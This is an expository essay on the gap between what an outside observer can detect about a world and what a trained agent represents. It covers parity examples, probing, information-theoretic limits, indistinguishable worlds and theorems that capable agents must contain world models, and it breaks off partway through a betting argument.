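# What an outside observer can detect about a world and what an agent in it learns to represent

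## The observer, the agent and the learned representation

In machine learning, an agent is a program that receives information about an environment and chooses actions in it. The environment can be a real room, a game or a few lines of code. Many agents are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers (the weights) that training adjusts, so nobody specifies in advance what such an agent will keep track of. Researchers usually know more about an agent's environment than the agent can find out. Even a capable agent often fails to learn regularities that researchers have discovered in its environment, for several different reasons.

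### A world, an agent and a string of bits

Here, a world has a true state at each moment and rules by which that state changes. The agent receives only observations, which depend on the state and usually leave most of it out. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner, where the world is the living room, the observation is a camera image, and the output goes to the motors. A neural network computes the output from the image, and its activations are the values its internal units take on for a given input. The agent's history is the full record of its observations and actions so far in the current run.

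The running example is a much smaller world. At each step, a source emits a random bit, 0 or 1 with equal chance. The hidden state is the parity of the 1s so far, meaning whether their count is even or odd. It starts even and flips only when the bit is 1, so the bits 1, 0, 1, 1 produce the states odd, odd, even, odd. The agent receives the bits but never the parity.

Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, turned this into a task for agents that learn from reward. At each step, a coin toss decides whether the agent or the source picks the next bit. The agent also receives the number of steps left and a signal for whether the current step is its own. It gets a reward only at the end, which is 1 if the count of 1s is even and 0 otherwise. Anyone who has all the bits can work out the state with certainty, using a single bit of memory.

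### Five claims about one fact

If the count of 1s is odd at some step, a person who says that this fact is "there" for the agent, or that the agent "has" it, could mean any of the following.

| Claim | Meaning | In the parity example |
|---|---|---|
| An outside observer can detect the fact | Someone with access that the agent lacks can establish it | The experimenter's program stores the parity and can print it at every step |
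| The fact is available to the agent | Some method could compute it from the agent's own history | The agent has received every bit, so counting the 1s gives the answer |
| The agent's architecture could learn it (its supervised capacity) | The same kind of network predicts the fact when researchers train it directly on labels | A fresh copy of the network trains on strings marked "even" or "odd" at each step, then marks new strings correctly |
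| The trained network encodes it | A simple function, fitted afterwards, reads the fact from the activations better than controls do | From the activations at step 20 alone, a linear function can tell even from odd |
| The network uses it | Changing the encoding changes the output in the way the fact predicts | Someone pushes the activations from "odd" to "even" before the last step, and the agent picks 0 instead of 1 |

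Each of these can hold while the next one fails. Suppose the experimenter can read the parity of the source's bits off a screen, but the agent's receiver drops one of the bits. The missing bit was equally likely to be 0 or 1, so given the bits the agent did receive, the parity is equally likely to be even or odd. No amount of training will get the agent's accuracy above 50%.

Availability means only that some method exists for computing a property from what the agent receives. A network whose input is a window of the last eight bits cannot compute the parity of a string of thirty, although the agent has received all thirty. Even a network that receives the whole string may fail. In Allchin's supervised tests, a recurrent network, which carries a summary forward from step to step, labelled parity perfectly on strings four times longer than those in its training. A plain transformer (the architecture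 behind most language models) had the full string as input but scored 0.54, about what guessing gives.

An architecture that learns parity from labels may fail to learn it when its only training signal is one reward at the end of a run. Allchin's weakest training method left the same kind of recurrent network with no readable trace of the parity.

An agent can also encode a fact without using it. Li and colleagues describe how this could happen if one part of the activations contains the fact and the later layers read only the other part. A parity agent built that way would encode a perfect running count but choose its last bit as if it had none. To test for use, Allchin edits the activations along the direction that separates the states and checks whether the agent's preferred action changes as it should under the rules of the world. He compares the effect with that of an equally large edit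 in a random direction.

Each claim in the table roughly implies the ones above it. A network cannot use a fact that it does not encode, and it cannot reliably encode a fact that its history does not determine. The implication is least reliable for supervised capacity, because training on labels can fail too. A poor score reflects only one training procedure, and another might do better. Failure to find an encoding is also weaker evidence of its absence than it seems, since the fact may be encoded in a form too complex for a simple function to read.

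Good behaviour does not show which of the five claims is true. Li and colleagues point out that a program could predict every next position in tic-tac-toe from a stored table of move sequences, and that calling this table a model of the game would be unhelpful. Similarly, a table with about 4.3 billion entries could give the parity of every 32-bit string.

### Spontaneous learning, and the basic idea of a probe

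Whether a network encodes a fact is a separate question from how it came to encode it. A network has learned a fact spontaneously if no label, prompt or training loss (the error score that training reduces) specified that fact. Allchin trained some comparison agents with an extra loss for predicting the true state at every step, so a parity encoding in those networks is expected and not spontaneous. His ordinary agents get only the final reward, which depends on the parity at the end of the run but does not specify it at earlier steps, so any parity encoding found in them is spontaneous.

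The word "spontaneously" also applies at run time. A language model that brings up a fact only when prompted for it has not activated that fact spontaneously.

Li and colleagues use "emergent" in a similar sense, but their term excludes any fact that a simple function could read from the network's output. On its last move, a parity agent that plays well picks 1 if the count is odd and 0 if it is even. Its choice reveals the parity, so at that step the parity is spontaneous but not emergent. Li and colleagues' main example, which meets the condition more easily, is a network that Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. Radford's group found a single neuron that tracked whether the reviewer was pleased, although nobody had given the network labels for sentiment. When they held the neuron at one value the network wrote positive text, and at another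 value it wrote negative text, so the network used the fact as well as encoding it.

Researchers usually read activations with a probe, a small classifier trained on them. They freeze the trained network, run it on many strings, and record the activations and the true parity at every step. They then train the probe to predict the parity from the activations and test it on strings not used in its training. Most probes are linear, meaning that they compare a weighted sum of the activations with a threshold. Researchers restrict probes in this way because a powerful classifier could find a raw copy of the bits in the activations and do the counting itself, so its success would be little evidence of what the network had computed. Even simple probes can learn a certain amount by themselves, so careful studies add controls.

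### What the observer has that the agent lacks

The observer's most obvious advantage is access to the world's true state. In a simulated world, the experimenter's program stores that state, which provides the labels needed to train a probe. Outside simulations the advantage shrinks. Li and colleagues give the example of a network that reads handwritten digits. Its world consists of people with pens, and no one can describe the state of that world mathematically. Researchers do know the ten digits those people were trying to draw, and they have to rely on that partial knowledge.

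Knowledge of the rules is worth something even to an observer who cannot see the state. An experimenter who had lost the stored parity could recompute it from the bits, because she knows that a 1 flips it. The rules also give the best possible score before any agent exists. Allchin computes it by working backwards from the end of the run. Half the time the agent picks the last bit, and if it has the parity it can always finish on an even count. Half the time the source picks, and the result is a coin toss. The best achievable success rate is therefore

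0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75,

whatever the state before that step and however long the string. Random play succeeds half the time, or two-thirds as often as the best play. The calculation also shows how little the task asks for: the parity matters to one choice per run, and only in the runs where the agent gets the last move. The agent has no such benchmark. From its rewards alone it cannot tell whether a 50% success rate is dismal or as good as the world permits.

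An outside observer can also combine records from many runs. Suppose the source produced 1s 51% of the time. In a single run of 32 bits, this bias adds about a third of a 1 on average, against a standard deviation of nearly three, so nobody could detect it from that run. In a million recorded bits, the surplus is about 10,000 against a standard deviation of 500, which is unmistakable. Training also includes many runs, roughly 384,000 for each agent in Allchin's main setup, but the agent doesn't keep a record of them to compare. They affect it only by changing its weights, and those changes depend on reward. A bias that made no difference to reward could easily leave no trace in the weights.

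The observer's last advantage is that she already has a question in mind, which requires no extra data. Five bits can form 32 strings, and there are over four billion ways to label each string 0 or 1, one of which is parity. The observer has already chosen parity, and the labels she gives to a probe encode that choice. Training by reward has to single out parity from all the other possibilities using only one number per run.

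### Where the distinction comes from

The worry that an observer's description may be mistaken for the agent's own is older than machine learning. The biologist Jakob von Uexküll built a research programme on it. In *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans* (1934), he held that each animal has its own environment, made up of what it perceives and what it brings about, and that research should begin by working out what that environment contains. A tick, for example, picks out butyric acid from among the things around it. He argued that everything else a person sees around the tick belongs to the person's own environment. *The Theory of Meaning* (1982 in English) adds that an animal never acts as an observer and so never deals with neutral objects. The same stone is a support for someone walking on it and a missile for someone throwing it at a dog. Uexküll was writing about animals as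 subjects and opposed the view that they are machines. The five claims separate the observer's viewpoint from the agent's, as he did, but don't require the agent to be a subject.

Roboticists approached the problem from the agent's side, since they build the agent. Rodney Brooks, in his essay "Intelligence without Representation" (1991), argued that simple robots can do without a central model of the world by using the world itself as the model. On his account, the observer reads a central representation into the robot's behaviour. Clancey (1989), in *The Frame of Reference Problem in Cognitive Modeling*, had already asked of several such machines whether the representations belong to the robot, the designer or the observer. One of his cases is AARON, Harold Cohen's drawing program. People see depth in its pictures of figures in a garden, but the program follows two-dimensional constraints,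 such as finding enough empty space, and keeps no mental picture of the drawing it is making. Clancey concluded that most existing cognitive models were descriptions from an observer's standpoint, and that modellers had mistaken them for mechanisms inside the agent.

He also denied that there is any objective description of the world, even the designer's, to compare the agent with. This objection has little force for the parity world, because its state is whatever the program defines it to be. It has more force for a living room, where someone has to decide what counts as a fact about the room before anyone can look for that fact in a network.

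Pfeifer and Scheier (1998), in *Representation in Natural and Artificial Agents*, divided the frame-of-reference problem into parts. An observer's description of behaviour is not the mechanism behind it. Behaviour arises from the interaction between agent and environment, so internal mechanisms alone cannot explain it. Complicated behaviour need not have a complicated cause. Their Didabots, small robots in an arena strewn with styrofoam cubes, push the cubes into a few clusters or against the wall within about twenty minutes. An onlooker would say that the robots are tidying up. Each robot has a small network with one rule, which is to turn away from whichever side the sensors respond on. The network contains no representation of cubes, pushing or clusters, and if someone moves the sensors to the front, the robots mostly avoid the cubes instead. In the chapter *Embodied Cognitive Science*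 of their textbook *Understanding Intelligence* (1999), they treat even an animal's "task" as something the observer attributes to it.

The Didabots show that a robot can produce a pattern without representing it, but they are a poor guide to whether a trained network that produces a similar pattern represents it. The people who built the Didabots knew the whole mechanism and could see that it didn't represent the pattern. With a trained network, engineers choose the architecture and the training signal, but training produces the mechanism. The textbook chapter warns that robots which learn or evolve become harder for their designers to understand. Researchers need measurements to conclude that such an agent lacks a representation, just as they do to conclude that it has one.

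## Which facts reach the agent at all

A fact about the world may never reach the agent. If the agent's history contains no trace of the fact, no architecture or training method can put it into the agent's activations.

### The data-processing inequality

In information theory, the mutual information I(F; H) between a fact F and a history H measures, in bits, how much the history reveals about the fact. It is the uncertainty about F before anyone looks at H, minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A fact with two equally likely values starts with one bit of uncertainty, so I(F; H) is 1 if the history settles the fact and 0 if the two values remain equally likely.

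A network computes its activations, Z, from the history. The data-processing inequality states that

I(F; Z) ≤ I(F; H).

Processing can preserve or destroy information about the fact but can't create it, because the activations depend only on the history and perhaps on random noise unrelated to the fact. *AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) states that Z preserves all the history's information about the fact exactly when Z is a sufficient statistic, meaning that the full history would add nothing about the fact once Z is known. If the fact is the parity of a string, one stored bit is enough.

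This ceiling applies to facts that vary from run to run. A fact that holds in every run, such as a bias in the source, can also reach the network through its weights, and the ceiling then depends on everything in the training runs.

Take a string of thirty fair, independent bits. The full string determines the parity, so it carries the whole bit of information. If any one of the thirty is missing, as with the faulty receiver, even and odd are equally likely again and the uncertainty is as large as it was at the start:

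I(parity; all 30 bits) = 1 − 0 = 1

I(parity; any 29 bits) = 1 − 1 = 0

An agent that sees only the last eight bits is missing the other 22, so its activations contain no information about the parity. A probe trained on those activations would be right half the time on new strings, however large the network.

Few facts are lost as abruptly as parity when a bit is missing. An agent with 29 of the 30 bits can still tell about 93% of the time whether the string has more than fifteen 1s. The result for parity also depends on the bits being fair. If the source produced 1s 90% of the time, an agent missing one bit could assume it was a 1 and get the parity right 90% of the time. But this advantage shrinks quickly as more bits go missing. The chance that k missing bits contain an even number of 1s is (1 + (−0.8)^k)/2, or 0.504 for 22 bits.

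### Worlds that no agent can tell apart

Suppose the parity world has two versions, one in which the stored count starts at even and one in which it starts at odd. The source emits bits in the same way in both, so an agent that receives only bits cannot tell which version it is in. The final reward does distinguish them, because the same string earns 1 in one version and 0 in the other. If the experimenter removes the reward, only she can tell the two versions apart.

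Rosas and colleagues study the general case for a practical reason. Engineers may want to test an AI agent in a simulated world before they release it, but accurate simulations take a lot of computing power. Testing a simple robot doesn't require simulating the quantum physics of the whole planet, so Rosas and colleagues ask how much of a world engineers can leave out without any agent being able to notice.

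Which facts can reach the agent depends on what Rosas and colleagues call the interface, which gives the probability of every sequence of outcomes for every possible sequence of actions. An outcome can include a reward as well as an observation. Suppose two worlds have the same interface. The agent chooses its first action without any information about which world it is in, and both worlds return each outcome with the same probability. It chooses its next action based on that history, and the probabilities match again, and so on for each later step. Every history therefore has the same probability in both worlds, so the history carries zero bits about which world the agent is in. By the data-processing inequality, the agent's activations also carry zero bits about this. The argument holds however intelligent the agent is.

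The paper's example is a robot with a deck of 13 cards, some red and some black. At each step the robot either moves the top card to the bottom or shuffles the deck. Its sensor detects the colour of the top card but not its suit or number. The obvious world model stores the order of the cards, which has 13!, or about 6.2 billion, possibilities (the paper gives a figure ten times too large).

Bisimulation, the standard way to shrink such a model, merges two states if, for every action, they produce each outcome with the same probability and lead to each group of merged states with the same probability. In the card world, it merges two orders if they have red and black cards in the same positions. With seven red cards and six black ones, this reduces the 6.2 billion orders to 1,716 colour patterns. The robot's interface stays the same, so no robot with this sensor could detect the change.

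Rosas and colleagues describe a different reduction, which leaves out the deck and tracks what the robot has learned. To predict the next colour, the robot needs only the numbers of red and black cards drawn since the last shuffle. By their rough estimate, this takes 13², or 169, states. But these two numbers are enough only if the robot reshuffles before it gets through the deck. After a full pass, the same cards return in the same order, so the robot can predict better by remembering the sequence of colours. Even then, it has fewer than 16,400 sequences to distinguish.

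An observer who uses the original model could ask whether a robot's network encodes which of two red cards is on top. Her program stores the order, so she has perfect labels. But the interface gives the robot the same input for either order, so the network cannot encode it. If a probe did beat chance, she should suspect a fault in the probe or a leak in the simulation.

Merging states doesn't always produce the smallest model. Suppose that, for any sequence of actions and outcomes, the probability from state C equals the probability from A plus that from B minus that from D. Bisimulation can't remove C, because no other state behaves the same way. But a smaller model can replace C with a mixture of A, B and D, using weights of 1, 1 and −1, which add up to one. The model still gives correct probabilities for everything the agent could observe. Rosas and colleagues show that models that allow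 such weights, called quasi-probabilities, can always reach the smallest possible number of states.

The observer cannot run the model from state to state and watch what happens, because no program can put a world into state D with a probability of −1. She gets correct predictions about outcomes but no sequence of events behind them. This is the paper's trade-off between efficiency and interpretability. A third aim, running a model backwards from a bad outcome to find its origin, imposes further conditions. The card world does not meet them because of the shuffling, but it would if the robot's second action moved the bottom card to the top.

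Models that use only past actions and outcomes are easier to reduce. Two histories belong in the same group if they give the same probabilities for all future outcomes under every course of action. These groups are the states of the smallest predictive model, called the ε-transducer, and Rosas and colleagues prove that every predictive model of the interface reduces to it. They conclude that the ε-transducer establishes what an agent can learn through that interface. Their conclusion holds for anything that helps to predict the future, but other facts are also available to the agent. For example, the robot's history still contains the colour of the top card just before the last shuffle, which the ε-transducer drops because it makes no difference to what comes next.

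All of these results require the reduced world to match the original exactly. Rosas and colleagues leave approximate matches to later work. An agent with enough observations might be able to tell an approximate simulation from the original world.

### Facts that appear only to an agent that runs the right experiment

The interface covers every sequence of actions, but an agent takes only one sequence in each run. Two worlds with different interfaces still produce the same histories for an agent that never takes an action on which they differ.

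*Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (Six, Panse and colleagues, 2026) presents Pinductor, a system that has a language model write the rules of a small world as a program, using recordings of someone acting in it. Pinductor then plans with that program. In one of the worlds, a gripper moves along a row of three columns and stacks numbered blocks. It senses only the stack at its current column and the block it holds. If it tries to move past the end of the row, it stays where it is.

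The recordings for this world came from a solver that always took a shortest route to the goal, so in 780 steps it never pushed the gripper against the end of the row. A world in which the gripper wraps round to the other end would have produced the same recordings. Given these recordings, two of ten runs settled on the wrap-around rule, and those two earned nothing in any of their test episodes. The other eight settled on the correct rule, that the gripper stops at the end. Since the recordings fit both rules equally well, Six and colleagues don't count the eight correct runs as learning from data, and suggest that the rule may have come from the language model's prior.

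Pinductor then acted in the world, where a single push against the end of the row could have shown that the row does not wrap around. Three runs that had started with a fully correct program switched to the wrap-around rule during this stage, and only one switched back. Episodes with a wrong program spent 38% of their actions on moves that changed nothing, compared with 6% for episodes with a correct one. Many of those moves were presumably pushes against the end of the row, which are evidence against wrap-around, so the system probably had access to this fact by then but failed to learn it.

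An agent's actions can also let it detect a fact that it otherwise could not. In Allchin's version of the parity world, the agent picks about half the bits itself. Suppose it has a window of eight steps that also shows which bits were its own, and it uses each of its turns to make the parity even. The parity at any later step then depends only on the bits since its last turn, which are nearly always in the window. The method fails only if the source picks eight bits in a row, which happens in about one in twenty 32-step runs. The earlier calculation still holds for independent bits, but here the agent's bits depend on bits that have left the window, and so carry information about them.

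### The search for a lattice in cosmic rays

Physicists already simulate the strong nuclear force by replacing continuous space and time with a grid of points, or lattice, and computing what happens in a region a few millionths of a billionth of a metre across. In *Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation*, Beane, Davoudi and Savage (2012) argue that if a future civilisation simulated a whole universe this way, the inhabitants of that universe might be able to detect the grid by experiment.

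The proposal assumes that the simulation runs on a classical computer and uses a cubic grid. It also assumes that the simulation is an early effort, which puts matter on the grid in the way that takes the least computation and leaves out the correction terms that physicists add to reduce errors. Beane and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what methods future simulators would use, and pick one feature of present methods that might survive.

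Some effects of a grid would be hard to distinguish from ordinary physics. Under these assumptions, the grid adds a small amount to the electron's magnetic strength, in proportion to the electron's mass and the grid spacing. But measuring that strength is also the best way to determine the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, so a world with a coarser grid and a slightly smaller constant would give the same reading. Measuring the muon, a heavier relative of the electron, as well would help separate the two, because the grid's contribution grows with mass. Even then, undiscovered particles or forces could produce a similar discrepancy.

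A cubic grid would have a more distinctive effect. It would make physics differ slightly with direction, because neighbouring points are closer together along a cube's axes than along its diagonals. The difference matters only for particles with extremely high energies, whose wavelengths are close to the grid spacing. Cosmic rays are the most energetic particles physicists observe, and Beane and colleagues calculate from the highest-energy ones that any such grid must have a spacing below about 2 × 10⁻²⁷ metres, hundreds of billions of times smaller than a proton.

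A finer grid, if one exists, might show up in the arrival directions of the most energetic cosmic rays. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of possible signs of technology, describes a test based on a known energy limit. Protons above about 5 × 10¹⁹ electronvolts should lose energy in collisions with the faint radiation left over from the early universe. On a grid, this limit would vary with the direction of travel relative to the grid's axes. Repeating experiments at everyday energies would not reveal this variation, so physicists have to compare rare particles arriving from many directions.

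The physicist Jim Kakalios objected, in Inside Science's *What if Reality Was Really Just Sim Universe?* (2012), that neither result would settle whether the universe is a simulation. If physicists found nothing, the simulators might have used another kind of grid. Space and time might also naturally have the pattern, so finding it wouldn't settle the question either. This second point is a case of matching interfaces. A simulated cubic grid and a natural one with the same spacing and laws would give physicists the same results in every experiment. The right experiment could reveal the grid, but not that somebody had built it.

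### What a language model recovered from bare sequences

Six and colleagues also tested how much of a world's structure a language model could work out from a record of actions and observations alone. They took sequences recorded in seven small worlds and removed each world's name and description, the rewards and the end-of-episode signal. They also replaced the name of the observation type with a neutral label. The model then had to describe the states, actions and objects. The researchers repeated this with three sets of recordings per world and compared the answers with the true rules.

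| World | What it contains | What the model inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | A bare room with a goal | Walls and floor correct; it took the agent's own marker for a fixed object |
| Corners | A room with the goal in a random corner | It confused or swapped the agent and the goal in most runs |
| Lava | A room divided by a wall of lava with one gap | It called lava an "unclear entity" and never a hazard |
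| Four rooms | Four rooms joined by doorways | It took the agent's marker for a fixed object, a door or the goal |
| Unlock | A key, a locked door and a goal behind it | It worked out the key, the states of the door and the action that opens it in most runs |
| Block | The gripper and its stacks | It worked out the six blocks, the stacking rule and the pick-up and put-down actions in all runs |
| MineSweeper (easy) | A 4 × 4 board with hidden mines | It got the number of actions right but not their roles, and never identified the game |

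In every world except MineSweeper, the model also described the layout of the observations and the roles of the actions correctly in all runs. In the block world, it even correctly stated that each observation showed only one stack out of several. The block-world result is the strongest because Six and colleagues wrote that version of the world themselves, while the five room worlds come from MiniGrid, a public collection that was probably in the model's training data. In a separate experiment that also replaced meaningful names with uninformative labels, 48 of 50 Pinductor runs still mentioned MiniGrid in their output. The scoring also relied on judgement, with no numerical measure of how much the model got right.

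The model failed on lava because the researchers removed rewards and end signals. In the true world, stepping into lava ends the episode with a reward of zero. Without those signals, lava is just a number in some cells of the grid. A few clues may have remained. A recording might stop after a step into lava, but recordings also stop when the agent reaches the goal. A demonstrator who steers round the lava also provides a hint, although people steer round harmless obstacles too. So the sequences didn't rule out that lava was a hazard, but they provided little evidence for it.

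Six and colleagues attribute the failure to the missing reward. Their control restored the original names but not the rewards, so it didn't test this explanation directly. Restoring the rewards might not have been enough. When the full system received rewards and end signals but no description of the task, it scored zero on Lava in all nine episodes, though it could have failed there for other reasons. With a full description it won 83% of episodes, but five of the ten final programs still treated lava as impassable rather than deadly. These five scored 0.457 on average, against 0.514 for the correct programs. The two rules differ only in what happens when an agent tries to step into lava, so a planner that avoids lava under either rule gathers no evidence about which one is correct.

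In MineSweeper the model received strings of thirteen 0s and 1s. In two of the three runs it found that each string contained exactly four 1s. This pattern comes from the data format, which has four groups of digits with a single 1 in each, and has nothing to do with mines. The observations always contained the number of mines next to the chosen square.

The model usually treated the agent's marker as part of the scenery, an error that is also hard to explain by missing information. In the room worlds, the agent always appears at the same place in its own field of view, while everything else shifts as it moves and turns. A marker that stays put while its surroundings move is good evidence of the agent's own position, and every sequence contained this evidence.

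## Which facts a capable agent has to encode

An agent doesn't need to keep every fact it receives to perform well. The parity agent gains nothing by remembering whether the third bit was a 1, as long as it tracks whether the running count is even or odd. But no agent can reach the best success rate of 0.75 without tracking parity in some form. Results of this kind are called selection theorems. They show that an agent must have certain internal structure to perform well on a family of tasks. They apply only to agents that already perform well, and training may not produce such an agent even when a useful fact is available.

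### The good regulator theorem

The best-known early claim of this kind is the title of a 1970 paper by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". In their setup, a system's state S and a regulator's response R together determine an outcome Z. A regulator is good if it makes the entropy of Z (the uncertainty about its value, in bits) as low as possible. Conant and Ashby concluded that the simplest good regulator always gives the same response to the same state. They treated this mapping from states to responses as the regulator's model of the system.

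In *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, Thobani goes through the proof. If a good regulator sometimes gives two different responses to one state, both must lead to the same outcome, since otherwise the outcome would be less predictable than it could be. Dropping one of the two responses therefore leaves a regulator that is just as good and has a single response for each state.

This argument doesn't require a regulator to respond differently to different states. Thobani imagines a golfer on a green that slopes so that every ball rolls into the hole. The state S is the hole's location, and the response R is the angle at which the golfer holds the putter. A golfer who always putts at 63 degrees is a perfect regulator. The angle is a function of the hole's location, but only because it is constant, so it carries no information about where the hole is. The definition of "good"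 is also odd, because a regulator that always produced the same bad outcome would make Z perfectly predictable and so count as good. The proof also shows only that some good regulator has one response per state, whereas the title is about every good regulator.

*The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) also notes complaints that the good regulator theorem defines "model" and "goodness" loosely and that the proof does not clearly establish the main claim. John Wentworth, in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, wrote that the original paper's title and summary might be the most misleading he had seen in mathematics.

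Control theorists later proved a stricter result, the internal model principle. Under its assumptions, different states of the outside disturbance must produce different states of the controller, so a constant response no longer qualifies as a model. Thobani argues this is still too permissive. In his counterexample, a bicycle's suspension spring is the controller and the bumpy ground is the disturbance. Each height of the ground gives the spring a different length, but the spring makes no predictions about the ground. He proposes that a model should make predictions that represent variables in the system and that the agent can use to guide its behaviour.

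*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) proves that every good regulator *has* a model, in the sense that someone can consistently interpret its internal states as beliefs about its environment. The theorem guarantees that such an interpretation exists, but a simpler model might fit the same regulator equally well, and the environment in the interpretation need not be the true one. This result is much closer to Clancey's account, in which an observer attributes a representation to a machine, than to a finding about what the machine contains.

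Wentworth's repair changes the task so that the regulator receives its information in two parts. It can keep only a summary of the first part, and the second part then determines which game it has to play. If every difference in what the first part implies about the system changes the best play in at least one game, the summary has to preserve the whole probability distribution over the system's states (the belief state). Thobani's golfer would need to know where the hole was if the second part could reveal that today's green was flat. The later theorems also depend on the idea that an agent must keep more information when it has to be ready for many goals.

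### Recovering the rules of a world from an agent's choices

The term "world model" has several meanings. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists predictive models, video generators and learned simulators among them, and adds that a world model need not capture every aspect of the environment. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) define the term narrowly as an approximate table of transition probabilities, which gives the chance of each next state for every state and action.

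The world has finitely many states and fixed rules, and an agent can get from any state to any other. The agent observes the state completely and always makes the same choice in the same situation. It can take on goals such as "reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", including goals that offer a choice between two such sequences. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The only other assumption is that the agent is competent, meaning that for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible, where δ is the permitted failure rate, or regret.

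An observer can estimate a probability from such an agent's choices. For example, suppose a robot pushes a stiff door, which opens with probability p. The observer gives the robot a goal it can meet in either of two ways, by pushing the door 100 times and having it open at most r times or by having it open more than r times in 100 pushes. Each way starts with a different action, so the robot's first move reveals its choice. At r = 0 the robot should pick "more than r", and at r = 100 it should pick "at most r". If p is 0.3, a perfect robot switches at about r = 30. The observer repeats the question for each r, finds where the robot switches and divides that r by 100 to estimate p without watching the door.

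Richens and colleagues prove that the error in each estimated probability is at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For a transition with a probability of 50% and an agent with a regret of 5%, the error bound is about 7 percentage points at depth 101 and 0.7 points at depth 10,001. So an agent that can handle longer goals must have a more accurate model. The bound is weak for rare events. At depth 101, the bound for a transition with a probability of 1% is 1.4 points, which is more than the probability itself, so the theorem allows an agent to behave as if the transition never happened.

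The theorem also requires goals with more than one step. A myopic agent cares only about the state that immediately follows its action. Richens and colleagues construct a myopic agent whose choices are optimal whatever value a given transition probability takes, which proves that an observer can learn nothing about these probabilities from even a perfect myopic agent's choices. Thobani's golfer is a similar case.

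The experiment used a random world with 20 states and 5 actions, and agents that learned from recordings of random behaviour. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to any of them. The procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell roughly as 1/√n as the agents mastered deeper goals. This suggests that the procedure can work even when the theorem's assumptions are not met, at least in a world this small.

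An agent that meets any goal perfectly can still lack some knowledge of how its world works. Suppose each state has two parts, X and Y, and X influences Y within a single step. The transition table usually fits the opposite direction of influence just as well, so an agent that plans with the table does not need to know which direction is right. An agent that also had to cope with changes to the world's rules would need to know, as Richens and Everitt showed in 2024. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, adds that even an exact table does not settle counterfactual questions. Imagine a program that draws a random bit at each step and lets the agent press one of two buttons. In one version, both buttons display the bit. In the other, the second button displays its opposite. Each button shows a 1 half the time in both versions. A programmer who reads the code knows what the other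 button would have shown, but nothing in the agent's history or goals depends on that answer.

### Random choices and hidden states

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes two of the assumptions. The first is that the agent never randomises. An agent that randomises can hedge, which makes its choices less informative, but the observer can still recover the probabilities if the regret is below one half. The limit is one half because an agent that chooses between two incompatible outcomes by coin toss always gets at least half the best possible success rate, and the observer learns nothing from its choices.

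Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. The observer can ask the robot to choose between "the next r pushes all open the door", which has probability p^r, and "the next s pushes all fail", which has probability (1 − p)^s. If p is 0.3, a perfect robot prefers three failures in a row (0.343) to one success (0.3), and one success to four failures in a row (0.240). From these two choices, the observer can work out that p is between 0.276 and 0.318. With more such questions, the error shrinks in proportion to log n / n, faster than in the original theorem.

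His other extension is to worlds whose state is partly hidden. Strangely, the theorem holds even if every state gives the agent the same observation, so the agent never knows where it is. Cifuentes explains that the goals in the proof require almost no skill. After the first move, the agent can act at random, and it will eventually have tried the relevant action often enough. It only needs to know which of the two outcomes is more likely. The goals also refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve one without being able to tell.

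This does not conflict with the limit on what an agent can learn from its inputs. If an agent received the same observation at every step and still chose well, its knowledge of p must have come from somewhere else, such as a training reward computed from the true states. Cifuentes notes that the result fails if the goals refer to observations instead of states. An agent in the world with a single observation could then be optimal without knowing anything about the transition probabilities. He leaves open which probabilities an observer could recover in less extreme cases.

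### A model in the policy and a model in the activations

These procedures need only the agent's choices, so an observer can use them without access to the network's activations. Richens and colleagues point out that the choices are a function of the activations, and conclude that a capable agent's activations must encode a world model too. That is true if "encode" means that someone who can put every goal to the agent could in principle recover the information. A restricted probe may still be unable to read the model from the activations.

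An observer can recover p from an agent's answers even if the agent doesn't store p itself. Suppose the robot with the stiff door had a lookup table of 101 answers, one for each r from 0 to 100, and the answers changed from "more than r" to "at most r" at r = 30. An observer who asked all 101 questions would recover p ≈ 0.3. But no entry contains 0.3, and the robot consults only one entry per question. A network could in principle work the same way. A probe trained on its activations during a single question might then find the answer to that question and nothing else about p.

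An agent could also have an accurate model in its activations but plan badly with it, so an observer who judged it by its choices would underestimate what it knows. Richens and colleagues say that probing may then succeed where their procedure does not. They don't claim that the agent uses the model their procedure recovers, for instance to plan.

The procedures recover the rules of the world, which stay the same from run to run and which a trained network can store in its weights. Most probing experiments look instead for the current state, such as the parity at step 20. Richens and colleagues assume that the agent observes the state directly, so their theorem does not establish what an agent must remember. They acknowledge this limitation, and Nayebi's paper addresses it.

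### The betting argument

Nayebi reduces the question to bets. An agent faces two options, one with a win probability of 1/2 + m and the other with 1/2 − m, where m is the margin. It picks the wrong option with probability w, so its overall chance of winning is

(1 − w)(1/2 + m) + w(1/2 − m) = 1/2 + m − 2wm.

The best possible chance is 1/2 + m. Regret is the fraction of this best chance that the agent loses:

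regret = 2wm / (1/2 + m) = w × 4m / (1 + 2m).

Suppose the agent's regret on a bet is at most 5%. If m is 0.25, the better option wins three times out of four, and 4m/(1 + 2m) is 2/3. Then w, the probability that the agent picks the worse option, is at most 0.05 ÷ (2/3) = 0.075. The agent must pick the better option at least 92.5% of the time, so something in it has to distinguish this situation from one in which the other option is better.

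If m is 0.01, the better option wins 51% of the time. An agent that always picked the worse option would lose 4m/(1 + 2m), or about 3.9%, of the best possible success rate. That loss is within the limit, so the regret bound doesn't require the agent to encode which option is better. The same holds for any margin m below about 0.013.

An outside observer can easily detect the same bias. In 10,000 trials, the standard error of an observed frequency is 0.5/√10,000 = 0.005, so a frequency of 51% is two standard errors above 50%. The observer and the agent can have the same data and differ only in how much they lose by making a mistake.

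Goals that combine many trials change how much a mistake matters. In Nayebi's version, the agent chooses once, at the start, between "at most k successes in n attempts" and "more than k successes". For example, each attempt might succeed 51% of the time, with k set to half of n.
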